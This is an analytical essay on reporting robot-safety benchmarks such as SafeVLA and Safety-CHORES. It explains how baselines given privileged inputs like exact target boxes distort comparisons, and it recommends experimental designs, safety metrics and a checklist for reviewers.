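> Given [the information, and when the agent receives it], [the learner, and its training objective] reached [value] on [the quantity]. This value estimates what the same learner could achieve on this quantity with perfect [type of information]. It is not a limit on other methods or quantities.

For SafeVLA, a report could say, "Given exact target boxes at every step of the test, SPOC, trained only to imitate planners, reached 84.9% success on Safety-ObjNav. This estimates the success rate SPOC could reach with perfect target detection. It is not a limit on methods that use reinforcement learning, or on safety cost." The report can also give the same agent's 17.5 violations per episode, as a measurement rather than a bound.

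## How a privileged row distorts a safety comparison

Readers often rank all the rows of a results table together to find the best baseline and the new method's margin over it. Ranking the SafeVLA table this way compares ISA, which has only its cameras, with two SPOC agents that are given exact target boxes, as if all three had the same inputs. Including those two agents makes some of ISA's margins larger and others smaller.

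### The headline against every comparator

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues say that ISA reduces the cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the state-of-the-art method (FLaRe). This figure equals the percentage drop in total cost across the three tasks, from 62.796 for FLaRe to 10.310 for ISA. Averaging the reductions for each task would give 87.0%. Safety-Fetch makes up 69% of FLaRe's total, so the 83.58% figure mostly reflects that task.

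The same calculation works for every agent with results on all three tasks:

| Compared with | Test-time boxes | Summed cost | ISA's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC-SigLIP-S | exact | 77.570 | 86.7% |
| SPOC-SigLIP-L | none | 64.698 | 84.1% |
| FLaRe | none | 62.796 | 83.6% |
| SPOC-SigLIP-S | none | 53.142 | 80.6% |
| SPOC-SigLIP-L | exact | 47.992 | 78.5% |
| SPOC-DINOv2 | none | 37.762 | 72.7% |
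| FLaRe-RS | none | 30.441 | 66.1% |

ISA looks best when compared with a privileged agent. A writer could truthfully say that ISA causes 87% fewer violations than SPOC with perfect target detection. That version of SPOC has the most violations of any baseline in the table, even though it sounds harder to beat than ordinary SPOC. Against the other agent given boxes, ISA's reduction is smaller than the headline figure, so knowing that a baseline had boxes isn't enough to predict whether the reduction will be larger or smaller than the headline.

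Zhang and colleagues avoid this distortion by shading the privileged rows and basing their headline result on FLaRe, a baseline that also lacks ground-truth boxes. The choice of baseline matters more here than the boxes do, because FLaRe never trained on safety costs, while FLaRe-RS had them subtracted from its reward. Against FLaRe-RS, the reduction in safety cost is still large, at 66%, and FLaRe-RS also succeeds less often than ISA on every task.

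The headline result also depends on ISA's cost on Safety-Fetch, which Zhang and colleagues report as 8.084 in the main table but 8.984 in a later table on altered lighting and colours. With the higher figure, the reduction against FLaRe would be 82.1%.

The abstract's other figure, a 3.85% gain in success, appears to be relative. ISA's average success rate is 81.0% and FLaRe's is 78.0%, so the gain is about 3 percentage points.

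### Errors that come from ranking the rows together

The boxed agents narrow ISA's lead in success rate only on the navigation task, Safety-ObjNav, where ISA beats FLaRe by 4.3 points but the better boxed agent by only 1.6. A reader who ranks all the rows might conclude that ISA barely improves on existing agents, even though the runner-up received the target's location from the simulator. On Safety-PickUp, the best boxed agent ties with camera-only FLaRe-RS, and on Safety-Fetch both boxed agents finish behind FLaRe.

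A win by ISA over agents with exact boxes can reasonably count as stronger evidence on success, but not necessarily on cost. The boxes raised success in all six matched pairs, which made those agents harder to beat on that measure. They also raised cost in three of the pairs, so an agent with boxes can be easier to beat on safety than the same agent without them.

A privileged agent can also have the best safety result of any baseline. On Safety-PickUp, the lowest baseline cost is 3.888, from SPOC-SigLIP-L with boxes, while the lowest from a camera-only baseline is 5.713. ISA's cost of 0.372 is far below both. But a new camera-only method with a cost of 4.5 would have 21% fewer violations than the best existing baseline with the same inputs and still rank behind SPOC-SigLIP-L with boxes, so its developers might abandon a method that worked.

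Another error is to credit the safety method for a difference between baselines that were given different information. ISA reduces safety cost by 80.6% relative to SPOC-SigLIP-S with only cameras, and by 86.7% relative to the version that also has boxes. ISA is the same in both comparisons, so the additional 6 percentage points come entirely from the boxed agent's higher safety cost, which may be due to the boxes or to its separate training.

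Privileged rows can change the apparent relationship between success and safety. Among the six camera-only baselines on Safety-ObjNav, agents that succeed more often tend to have lower costs (correlation −0.72). The two agents given ground-truth boxes have both high success and high cost, and including them brings the correlation to −0.08. Six or eight agents are too few to establish whether success and cost are related, but a reader looking at all eight could easily conclude that more capable agents are no safer.

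Violations caused by mistaking a dangerous object for the target may also largely disappear from a privileged row, even though the agent given the boxes is no more careful. A robot that had to find the target itself would still make these mistakes.

In Zhang and colleagues' breakdown by hazard, SPOC averaged 0.218 dangerous-equipment violations per episode, ISA 0.065 and FLaRe 0.020. FLaRe had no safety training, so its low figure may come from recognising targets better than SPOC does. If the breakdown covers the usual 200 episodes, ISA had about 13 such violations and FLaRe about 4, so chance could explain some of the gap between those two. Zhang and colleagues give no breakdown for the boxed agents, but a low dangerous-equipment figure for them would be poor evidence of caution, because the boxes could explain it.

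Results obtained with boxes can also be credited to an agent that has none. Zhang and colleagues justify building on SPOC partly by its 56% success rate on physical robots. Ehsani and colleagues report that average for the version with boxes from the Detic detector, while the camera-only version averaged 39.5%. In their introduction, they give the 56% as SPOC's result without mentioning the detector. Detic estimates its boxes without simulator information, but ISA starts from a SPOC agent that had no detector.

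### A safety limit taken from a baseline

Privilege can also affect how researchers train the new method. Zhang and colleagues set ISA's cost limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, which they say avoids an arbitrary absolute number. They also tried 10% and 50%, and found that stricter limits produced lower costs, possibly with a slight loss of success at 10%.

FLaRe is a peer, so ISA's limit of 2.3 does not depend on privileged test-time input. If another team copied the procedure but used boxed SPOC-SigLIP-S as the baseline, the limit on Safety-ObjNav would be 20% of that baseline's cost, or 4.7, about twice ISA's limit. FLaRe-RS, an agent with a simple penalty, would almost meet this limit already, with an average cost of 4.755. A method could then satisfy its safety constraint while being hardly safer than FLaRe-RS.

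A privileged baseline can also make the cost limit too strict. On Safety-PickUp, a limit set at 20% of the baseline's test cost is 1.4 for FLaRe but 0.8 for SPOC-SigLIP-L with ground-truth boxes. A camera-only method trained to the lower limit might give up some success to meet a limit derived from an agent with better information.

A clumsier peer gives a looser limit, so a peer's cost is not a neutral standard either. But a privileged baseline makes the limit depend on information that the robot under training does not have, and a reader who sees only "20% of the baseline" can't tell.

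### What separates ISA from the boxed agents

ISA differs from boxed SPOC-SigLIP-S in at least four ways. It was trained with reinforcement learning and under a safety constraint, it uses a different image encoder, and it receives no boxes. SPOC-SigLIP-L also learned from a larger dataset. Any of these differences could explain a gap in cost between ISA and either boxed agent.

Other rows allow narrower comparisons:

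| From | To | Main change | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC-SigLIP-S, exact boxes | SPOC-SigLIP-S | boxes removed | 77.6 → 53.1 |
| SPOC-SigLIP-S | SPOC-DINOv2 | image encoder | 53.1 → 37.8 |
| SPOC-DINOv2 | FLaRe | reinforcement learning | 37.8 → 62.8 |
| FLaRe | ISA | safety constraint | 62.8 → 10.3 |

The four steps from the boxed agent to ISA account for the whole difference of 67.3 violations. The first two steps do not involve safety training, and together they reduce violations by 39.8. Reinforcement learning then increases violations by 25.0, and the constraint reduces them by 52.5.

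The size of each step depends on the order in which the four ingredients change, so the steps can't be read as separate effects. Removing boxes from SPOC-SigLIP-L raises the summed cost from 48.0 to 64.7, so there is no single effect of boxes to subtract. Boxes might have a different effect again on an agent with a safety constraint, which could use them to stop searching sooner or to approach the target more slowly. No row gives boxes to ISA, FLaRe or SPOC-DINOv2, so the table doesn't show how boxes would affect those agents. Each step also includes chance differences between separately trained networks.

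Comparing FLaRe with ISA gives much better evidence about safety training, because both start from the same SPOC model and neither has boxes. FLaRe-RS, which subtracts costs from the reward, closes 62% of the gap between FLaRe's summed cost and ISA's, but its success rate on Safety-Fetch is only 45.0%, compared with 63.7% for ISA. Zhang and colleagues report that ISA's adjustable penalty achieved higher success than any fixed penalty that met the same cost limit.

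The effect attributed to "the safety constraint" comes from more than the penalty, because ISA's results also depend heavily on its training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues kept the constrained training but used simplified one-room scenes without the usual hazards, ISA's cost on Safety-ObjNav rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Both results were worse than FLaRe-RS's.

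Comparisons between unrelated robot systems can have similar problems even when none of them has privileged information. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) notes that some VLAs use only images while others also receive joint positions or the gripper's pose. Those are ordinary sensor readings, but an agent that has them may avoid collisions more easily than one that does not.

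### What later papers did with the rows

Two papers from autumn 2026 reuse Safety-CHORES, but both leave out the agents given ground-truth target boxes. Tayal and Nambi compare ShieldVLA with an "unconstrained VLA", SafeVLA and another safety method on the navigation and fetch tasks. Their only privileged agent is the exact-cost variant, which they test on the simple driving task.

Even with the boxed rows dropped, the comparison depends on which baseline is used. The unconstrained agent has costs of 13.2 on navigation and 14.1 on fetch, close to SPOC-DINOv2's in the SafeVLA table and far below FLaRe's on fetch. SafeVLA's summed cost on the two tasks is 60% lower than this agent's, whereas in the original table it is 82% lower than FLaRe's. Success rates are even harder to compare between the two papers, because Tayal and Nambi count only episodes without violations as successes.

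*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) drops all the SPOC rows. It adds a decoder to trained SafeVLA policies without changing their weights. The decoder sometimes replaces the policy's chosen action with one that looks more likely to lead to safe completion. On navigation with a policy trained for task success, the decoder's general version lowers average cost from 7.97 to 3.39, while success falls from 78.0% to 75.5%.

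The decoder also receives privileged information at test time: safety costs from the simulator, and the target's visibility and distance. Nguyen and colleagues call these inputs "monitor information". The policy without a decoder doesn't use them, so the fall in cost reflects both the new method and the extra information. A bumper on a real robot could report some of the collisions, but Safety-CHORES robots have no depth sensor to measure the target's distance. A reader who checks only the baselines for privileged information will miss that the new method uses it.

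The ablation is a fairer test of the method because it removes only the part of the score that estimates the chance of completing the task later. It keeps the rest of the decoder, including its access to the monitors. With that part included, violations were lower in five of six settings and average cost was lower in four. On navigation with the policy trained for task success, cost rose and success fell by 3 points.

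The rows without a decoder also provide a check on SafeVLA, because none of those agents had boxes. Summed over the three tasks, average cost was 24.7 for the policies trained for task success and 5.0 for the safety-trained ones. This 80% reduction is close to SafeVLA's original headline figure. However, the costs are much lower than in the SafeVLA table, so the policies trained for task success may not be the same FLaRe agents.

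These results are hard to check outside SafeVLA's benchmark. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) says that SafeVLA's cost exists only for its own environment, which is slightly too strong because Zhang and colleagues ran the same checks on iTHOR and ProcTHOR scenes, though these use the same simulator. Other papers' robots have no comparable cost, so the rows with ground-truth boxes in the SafeVLA table may look like the only evidence about boxes and safety, and readers may conclude more from those rows than the results support.

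*FetchBot* (2025), a paper outside Safety-CHORES about a robot that retrieves objects from clutter, handles its privileged row more carefully. It claims that its method beats the baselines "except the oracle, which is our state-based policy". The exception is in the same sentence as the claim, so a reader can't easily miss it. But the next sentence gives the method's 81.46% as the "highest average" success rate, although the oracle's performance is described as near-perfect. Anyone who quotes only that sentence would leave out the exception.

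### Whether a target box is a realistic input

Object detectors have improved so much that one could reasonably treat a target box as an ordinary input. On this view, agents given boxes are the realistic ones, because a deployed robot would run a detector anyway, and camera-only agents are artificially handicapped. Zeng and colleagues designed PoliFormer's BoxNav version to run on off-the-shelf detectors, and SPOC's average success on physical robots was higher with boxes from the Detic detector than without boxes.

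SafeVLA's robot test, a version of Safety-PickUp, supports this view. The policy received object poses estimated by FoundationPose, a pretrained model, and these poses give more geometric detail than a box. Zhang and colleagues report that the robot avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, and they provide videos of the test but no success rate or cost.

These are good reasons to include an agent with estimated boxes, but they don't justify replacing it with one that gets exact boxes. If detectors are as good as the argument assumes, the two agents should score about the same, and the researchers lose little by running the detector. If the scores differ, errors in the estimated boxes affect the results, and testing only with exact boxes would have hidden that.

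Giving a baseline ground-truth boxes could change its safety results more than a detector's average accuracy suggests. Detectors probably make more mistakes when the target is partly hidden or surrounded by similar objects, and a robot reaching for such a target is also more likely to knock something over. The baseline therefore avoids detector mistakes in the scenes where they could do the most damage.

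The physical SPOC trials hint at how estimated boxes might affect safety. In the pick-up task, the robot brought its gripper within 6 cm of the object in 13 of 15 trials with Detic's boxes and 10 of 15 without them, but it picked up the object in 7 trials either way. The boxes may have caused the additional close approaches, although 15 trials are too few to be sure. Ehsani and colleagues did not count what else the arm touched. In a cluttered scene, more reaching with the same number of successful grasps could easily cause more violations.

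Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the two later papers test estimated boxes on Safety-CHORES, so the safety cost of a SPOC agent with a real detector is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to run Detic or a newer detector on the simulated images. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for pose, using the same estimator in simulation and on their robot.

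## Designing and reporting a comparison that includes a privileged agent

Including boxed agents doesn't undermine a comparison if the researchers decide beforehand what those agents are for. The procedure below is for a team with a new safety method, a baseline and a household task such as Safety-Fetch. Most of it also works for other privileged information.

### Choose the question first

| Question | Agents to compare | Exact boxes needed? |
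|---|---|---|
| Which method is safer with equal inputs? | Baseline and safety method, cameras only | No |
| Would better target detection make this method safer? | The same method with and without boxes | Yes |
| Will the method still help once detection improves? | Both methods, each with and without boxes | Yes |

A team that only wants to answer the top question can leave out privileged agents. If a claim in a paper's abstract that a method is safer is based on a comparison with a baseline given ground-truth target boxes, none of the three questions has been answered.

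The team should also choose its main safety measure in advance. With five measures and several baselines, at least one result will probably look good by chance.

### Train all four agents

The basic design compares the baseline and the safety method, each with and without exact target boxes. All four agents need the same starting architecture, amount of training and test episodes. For SafeVLA, the agents would be FLaRe and ISA, each with and without boxes. The published table includes only two of these four, the camera-only versions.

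These are invented results for such an experiment, in violations per episode:

| | Cameras only | Exact boxes | Effect of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Safety method | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Effect of method | −8 | −3 | |

The safety method prevents 8 violations per episode when neither agent has boxes, but only 3 when both have them. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

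(3 − 6) − (4 − 12) = 5.

Subtracting the two box effects gives the same number, (3 − 4) − (6 − 12) = 5. One possible explanation is that most of the baseline's collisions happen while it wanders in search of the target. Boxes and safety training could both reduce wandering, so their benefits would overlap.

If the team had run only the camera-only safety method and the boxed baseline, it would have found a reduction of just 2 violations. That number combines the method's effect without boxes (−8) and the effect of removing them (+6), so it doesn't measure either one.

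The size of an interaction also depends on whether the method's advantage is measured in absolute or relative terms. In the example, the relative advantage shrinks from 67% to 50%. If the boxed baseline had 9 violations instead of 6, the absolute advantage would still shrink, from 8 to 6, but the relative advantage would be 67% in both columns. Papers should report both measures.

Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences. If each cell's average has an independent standard error of σ, the difference between two cells has a standard error of √2σ, and the interaction has a standard error of 2σ. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single method effect therefore takes twice as many runs per cell.

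### Check that the cost limit is not producing the result

A safety method that trains under a cost limit can create an interaction by itself. If boxes made ISA safer, its adjustable penalty would drop, and the agent could take more risks to complete more tasks. The versions with and without boxes might then have similar costs, slightly below the limit, and the benefit of the boxes would appear as a higher success rate.

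When a boxed and a camera-only agent have nearly equal costs but very different success rates, comparing cost alone would wrongly suggest that boxes don't help a safety-trained agent. To avoid this, the team can train each version under several cost limits and compare success at the same cost. Zhang and colleagues already trained camera-only ISA under three limits, so only the matching runs with boxes are missing.

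### Avoid confusing "no box" with "no target"

Researchers can save compute by training one network that receives boxes in a random half of its episodes, then testing it with and without boxes, instead of training separate boxed and camera-only networks.

SPOC's box encoding uses a dummy value to indicate that the target is out of view. If researchers switch the boxes off by sending that value at every step, the agent may drive past a target that its cameras can see, because the input indicates that the target is out of view. The network needs a separate value meaning "no box available", and has to be trained with it. Comparing the shared network with an ordinary camera-only agent is also useful, since learning to work both with and without boxes may make it worse at each.

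### Replace exact boxes with worse ones

The next agent to test uses estimated boxes from a real detector, run on the simulated images from the same episodes. Its result shows what one detector can do now, but doesn't identify which of the detector's errors matter or what a better detector would achieve. To find out, the team can start from exact boxes and damage them in controlled steps:

- **Missed detections.** Remove the box at 10%, 20% and 40% of the steps where the target is visible. Real detectors tend to miss the same object for many frames in a row, while SPOC has a memory of 100 steps and can probably bridge a gap of one or two. The test should therefore include long gaps as well as scattered ones.
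- **Shifted edges.** Move the box by a share s of its own width. The overlap between the old and new boxes, divided by the area they cover together, is then (1 − s)/(1 + s), or 0.82 for a 10% shift and 0.33 for a 50% shift. This ratio is the usual measure of detector accuracy, so it allows a comparison with real detectors. If the edges move separately, the code must also recalculate the area that SPOC receives, or the agent will get contradictory numbers.
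- **Wrong object.** Put the box around another visible object, preferably one that looks similar. This is probably the most dangerous error, because it can send the gripper towards a knife.
- **False alarms.** Add a box when the target isn't in view at all.

For each type of error, the team should plot success and cost against the amount of damage, and mark where the real detector falls. Success and cost belong in the same figure because a lower cost may only mean that the agent reaches fewer targets.

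Researchers should test two versions of the agent on the damaged boxes, one trained on perfect boxes and one trained on damaged boxes. If only the first does badly, the problem is that it learned to rely on every box, and better training may fix this without a better detector.

### Vary target and obstacle information separately

A second four-cell experiment can separate the effects of target and obstacle information by giving agents neither, only target boxes, only obstacle information, or both.

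The comparison can test whether different hazards depend on different information. If poor knowledge of obstacles causes SPOC's many corner and blind-spot collisions, exact obstacle information should prevent a large share of them, and target boxes should affect them only indirectly, by changing how long the search takes. Target boxes should have a larger effect on violations involving dangerous equipment. To prevent blind-spot collisions, the obstacle information has to cover things outside the camera images.

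A designer can easily leak the target's location by accident. If the simulator lists every object by name, the list includes the mug. If it lists everything except the mug, the agent can find the mug by looking for an object that isn't on the list. A map of occupied space avoids both problems because it has no labels and shows the mug like any other surface.

BEHAVIOR's *Benchmark Setup*, from an earlier version of the household-robot benchmark, suggests a ready-made series of inputs. It starts with onboard sensors and offers easier alternatives: the robot's exact location, a list of objects, a graph of all objects and their relationships, and everything the simulator can report. These levels are useful, but several reveal the target and the obstacles together, so they can't replace the separate test.

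### Measure safety in more than one way

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | All violations ÷ episodes | Looks good if the agent gives up early |
| Cost per step | All violations ÷ steps | Looks good if the agent stands still |
| Cost per success | Cost per episode ÷ success rate | Unstable when successes are rare |
| Safe success rate | Episodes completed without a violation ÷ all episodes | Ignores how bad the other episodes were |
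| Worst 5% | Average cost of the costliest 5% of episodes | Depends on only 10 episodes out of 200 |

Distance is often a better measure of exposure than steps, because a robot that isn't moving is unlikely to hit anything. Statisticians call the last measure in the table conditional value at risk, and Zhang and colleagues list it as future work.

These measures can rank the same two agents differently. Tayal and Nambi trained two versions of ShieldVLA on the fetch task, one using a plain signal of whether a collision had occurred and the other using a vision-language model's graded safety scores. The plain-signal version completed the task without a violation in 60% of episodes, against 49% for the graded version, but it averaged more violations per episode, 7.14 against 5.50. All the violations occurred in the remaining episodes, which averaged about 18 violations each for the plain-signal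 version and 11 for the graded one. Which version is safer depends on whether the owner cares more about frequent minor accidents or a few very bad episodes.

### Check what "success rate" means

For SafeVLA's ISA agent, Tayal and Nambi report success rates of 0.59 on navigation and 0.34 on fetch, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.865 and 0.637. The average number of violations on navigation is almost the same in the two papers, at 1.82 and 1.85, so the agent probably behaved similarly in both. Most of the navigation gap probably comes from the definition of success, since Tayal and Nambi count only successes without a violation.

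Comparing success rates that use different definitions can reverse a conclusion. Under Tayal and Nambi's definition, ShieldVLA has a higher success rate on navigation than SafeVLA, 0.68 against 0.59. Comparing that 0.68 with SafeVLA's 0.865, which uses a different definition, would make ShieldVLA look much worse.

Papers can avoid the confusion by reporting three numbers, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAFERELBENCH*, do for agents in which a vision-language model plans household tasks:

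- Success rate: the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task.
- Safe success rate: the share in which it completes the task and meets every safety condition.
- Safe share of successes: the safe success rate divided by the success rate.

Some of the tasks contain a hazard that depends on how objects are arranged, such as an object that will fall if the agent moves whatever is supporting it. Matched control tasks omit this kind of hazard. Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 94% of the control tasks, and 91% were completed safely. With the hazards present, it completed only 65% of the tasks, and only 33% were completed safely. The safe share of its successes therefore fell from about 97% to about 51%. Reporting only the success rate would have hidden most of this change.

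All seven agents in this benchmark received the same list of relevant objects and a formal description of the goal. A real robot might have neither, so the agents' scores may overstate how well they would perform in deployment. The shared inputs don't make the comparison between agents unfair.

### Count the right violations, and how bad they were

A safety rule may also be unsuited to the task, and a light touch may count the same as a hard blow. *SafeVLA-Bench* addresses both problems for robot arms, using recorded episodes from two existing benchmarks.

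A registry specifies which of eight types of rule apply to each task. For example, the limit on tilting a held object does not apply when the robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. Even so, some tasks seem to force violations. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode by every policy broke a rule. If target boxes helped an agent succeed more often at a task like this, unsafe successes would rise even if the agent moved carefully. Researchers should list such tasks separately or check whether the rule makes sense for them.

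For severity, each violation gets a depth between 0 and 1:

d = min(1, excess over the threshold ÷ (severe level − threshold)).

The threshold for contact force is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400. A contact of 201 newtons therefore has a depth of 0.005, one of 300 newtons has a depth of 0.5, and one of 500 newtons has a depth of 1. The Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the depth of the deepest violation in each episode, averaged over all episodes, with safe episodes counting as 0.

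Policies can rank differently on frequency and severity here too. On the kitchen tasks, the policy π₀ had the fewest unsafe successes of nine policies, at 12.3% of episodes, but the worst VSI. It also had the lowest success rate, 32.4%, so it had few successes that could be unsafe. A boxed agent can have more unsafe successes simply because it succeeds more often, so the share of successes that are safe is also useful.

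The VSI doesn't replace a count, because an agent that hits something once at 400 newtons gets the same score as one that does so twenty times. It also depends on its thresholds. Most rankings changed little when the thresholds changed moderately, but halving the force threshold considerably changed the ranking by safe episodes. A team that sets its own thresholds should repeat the analysis with at least one stricter set and one looser set.

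### Use the same episodes and several training runs

Every agent should face the same houses, targets and starting positions, so that a difference between agents can't come from one getting easier episodes. *SafeVLA-Bench* tested two groups of policies on separately drawn kitchen episodes, and it divides the groups with a line across its results table.

Because a few episodes can contribute most of the violations, the usual formula for a confidence interval may work badly. A paired bootstrap makes fewer assumptions:

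1. Draw 200 episodes at random from the 200 test episodes, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference in average cost between the two agents on this draw, using the same episodes for both.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For the four-cell design, step 2 can calculate the interaction instead.

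A bootstrap can only resample episodes that occurred in the test. If an agent has a disastrous episode once in 200 on average, the chance of seeing none in a test of 200 is (1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The bootstrap interval would then not reflect the risk at all. Even if none of the 200 episodes is disastrous, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. Claims about rare accidents therefore need many more episodes than claims about averages.

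The bootstrap over episodes also doesn't measure variation between training runs. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, additional training with safety labels raised the share of safe episodes from 85.0% to 90.8% on average over three runs, but to 94.5% in the best run. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the average gain by more than half.

A comparison needs repeated training runs of the baseline as well as the new method. Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA three times in each environment but compared it with a single figure for SafeVLA. On navigation, ShieldVLA's cost was 1.44 with a standard deviation of 0.23, against 1.82 for SafeVLA. If SafeVLA varies as much between runs, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. On fetch, the gap is about 5 standard errors by the same calculation, which is much more convincing.

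Zhang and colleagues also tested two other ways of updating ISA's penalty. On Safety-PickUp, these versions averaged 1.65 and 2.27 violations, compared with 0.37 for the standard one. Without repeated runs, readers cannot tell whether the standard update rule is better or the standard agent had a lucky run. If a study has only three runs per agent, printing all three results is the best way to show the variation.

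### Lay out the table so that nobody ranks the wrong rows

This sample table continues the invented example and adds agents that use estimated boxes. The last column shows the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes.

| Agent | Inputs at test time | Success | Safe success | Cost per episode (95% interval) | Cost per 100 steps | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cameras only** | | | | | | |
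| Baseline | 2 cameras, text | 50% | 14% | 12.0 (9.1–15.6) | 4.0 | 88 |
| Safety method | 2 cameras, text | 54% | 33% | 4.0 (3.1–5.2) | 1.3 | 27 |
| **Estimated boxes** | | | | | | |
| Baseline | 2 cameras, text, detector | 66% | 24% | 8.5 (6.4–11.2) | 3.2 | 67 |
| Safety method | 2 cameras, text, detector | 67% | 44% | 3.6 (2.8–4.7) | 1.3 | 25 |
| **Reference only, not ranked** | | | | | | |
| Baseline | 2 cameras, text, exact boxes | 80% | 34% | 6.0 (4.4–8.1) | 2.5 | 49 |
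| Safety method | 2 cameras, text, exact boxes | 79% | 56% | 3.0 (2.3–3.9) | 1.2 | 21 |

If an agent had privileged information only in training, the table should show this in a second column for inputs. Bold type should mark the best result only within a block of agents with the same inputs, and never in the reference block.

The headline result should come from a single block of the table, for example "With cameras only, the safety method reduced violations from 12.0 to 4.0 per episode." A sentence under the table should state which agent serves as a bound on which metric. Here, the safety method with ground-truth boxes could serve as a reference for both success and violations, but the baseline with those boxes only for success.

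The SafeVLA table would need few changes to fit this format. The two rows for SPOC with ground-truth boxes would move to the bottom, and a column for inputs would replace the orange shading. The main comparison with FLaRe could stay as it is.

### How the BEHAVIOR Challenge separates inputs

Competitions face the same problem on a larger scale because outside teams choose the inputs. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which simulated robots do long household chores, has tried two solutions.

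The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2025 created a standard track and a privileged track, with separate prizes. Teams in the privileged track could query the simulator for any information, including the exact positions of target objects. Both tracks allowed privileged information in training. Teams had to submit the code that passed observations to their policy, and the organisers inspected it by hand to check that each entry was in the right track.

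The standard track allowed entries to use segmentation from the simulator as well as colour and depth images. The outermost pixels labelled as an object give its exact bounding box, so a standard entry could have had the equivalent of ground-truth target boxes whenever the target was in view.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* puts both tracks in one ranking, with a column for the track. Its main score gives partial credit for completed parts of a task. These are the five entries with scores on the held-out test:

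| Rank | Team | Track | Tasks fully completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot Learning Collective | Standard | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2 | Comet | Standard | 11.4% | 0.251 |
| 3 | SimpleAI Robot | Standard | 10.8% | 0.159 |
| 4 | The North Star | Standard | 7.6% | 0.120 |
| 5 | Embodied Intelligence | Privileged | 5.2% | 0.095 |

The best privileged entry scored just over a third as much as the winner, so the privileged track didn't show an upper bound on performance. The result doesn't show that privileged information is useless either, because different teams built the entries and only 3 of the 18 were privileged. To measure the value of the information, the organisers could have asked each privileged team to enter the same system without it.

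The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has a single track, according to its *Evaluation and Rules*. Policies may use colour images, depth and the robot's readings of its own body. The rules ban ground-truth segmentation, exact object positions and the robot's global position during evaluation, but allow them in training. This makes the ranking much easier to interpret, but it means the challenge doesn't measure what better perception could add.

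Two other rules would also be useful in research papers. Teams run each test case once and may not combine their best results from several runs, and the organisers re-test the top five entries on hidden cases. In 2025, SimpleAI Robot led Comet 0.194 to 0.183 on the public cases but was well behind on the hidden ones.

Neither year's ranking includes a safety measure. The evaluation records how far the robot's base and hands travel to measure efficiency. A safety study could use these distances to measure exposure, for example by reporting collisions per metre.

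### What the full design costs

Training four agents three times each takes 12 runs per task, while a simple comparison of two agents takes 2. Zhang and colleagues trained on eight H100 GPUs, for 15 million steps on the two simpler tasks and 25 million on fetch. A version of FLaRe or ISA given ground-truth boxes would also need to start from a SPOC model given those boxes. Larger systems can take prohibitively long to train and evaluate this many times. Robot Learning Collective, the challenge's 2025 winner, reports that training on all of the challenge's data takes weeks and a full evaluation takes several days.

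A team that can't run the full comparison should prioritize repeated runs of the two camera-only agents, because the main safety claim depends on them. It can add the agent with ground-truth boxes later, or run it only on the task that needs the fewest resources. Most of the tests with damaged boxes need no new training, only more test episodes. If the team saves a full log of each episode, it can calculate extra safety metrics afterwards with almost no additional work.

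Rows labelled "estimated boxes" in different papers may not be comparable, because laboratories use different detectors and replace them often. A paper can address this by publishing the detector's name and version, its error rates on the test images and the curves from the damaged-box tests. Another laboratory can then measure its own detector's errors and use the curves to roughly estimate the result it would get. This is better than requiring everyone to use the same detector, which would make results comparable but soon out of date.

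### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who has only the paper can check the following:

1. Does the table or its caption give every agent's inputs at test time, including the new method's?
2. Does the main safety claim compare agents with the same inputs?
3. If the paper draws conclusions about boxes, does the same method appear with and without them?
4. Does "success" include episodes with violations? If the paper copies numbers from elsewhere, do they use the same definition?
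5. Is there any measure of exposure, such as steps or distance, and any measure of the worst episodes?
6. Did all agents face the same episodes, and did the baselines get as many training runs as the new method?
7. Are there intervals for cost as well as for success?
8. If the paper uses "upper bound" or "oracle", does it name the quantity, and was that agent trained to improve it?
9. Would the conclusion survive if someone deleted every privileged row?
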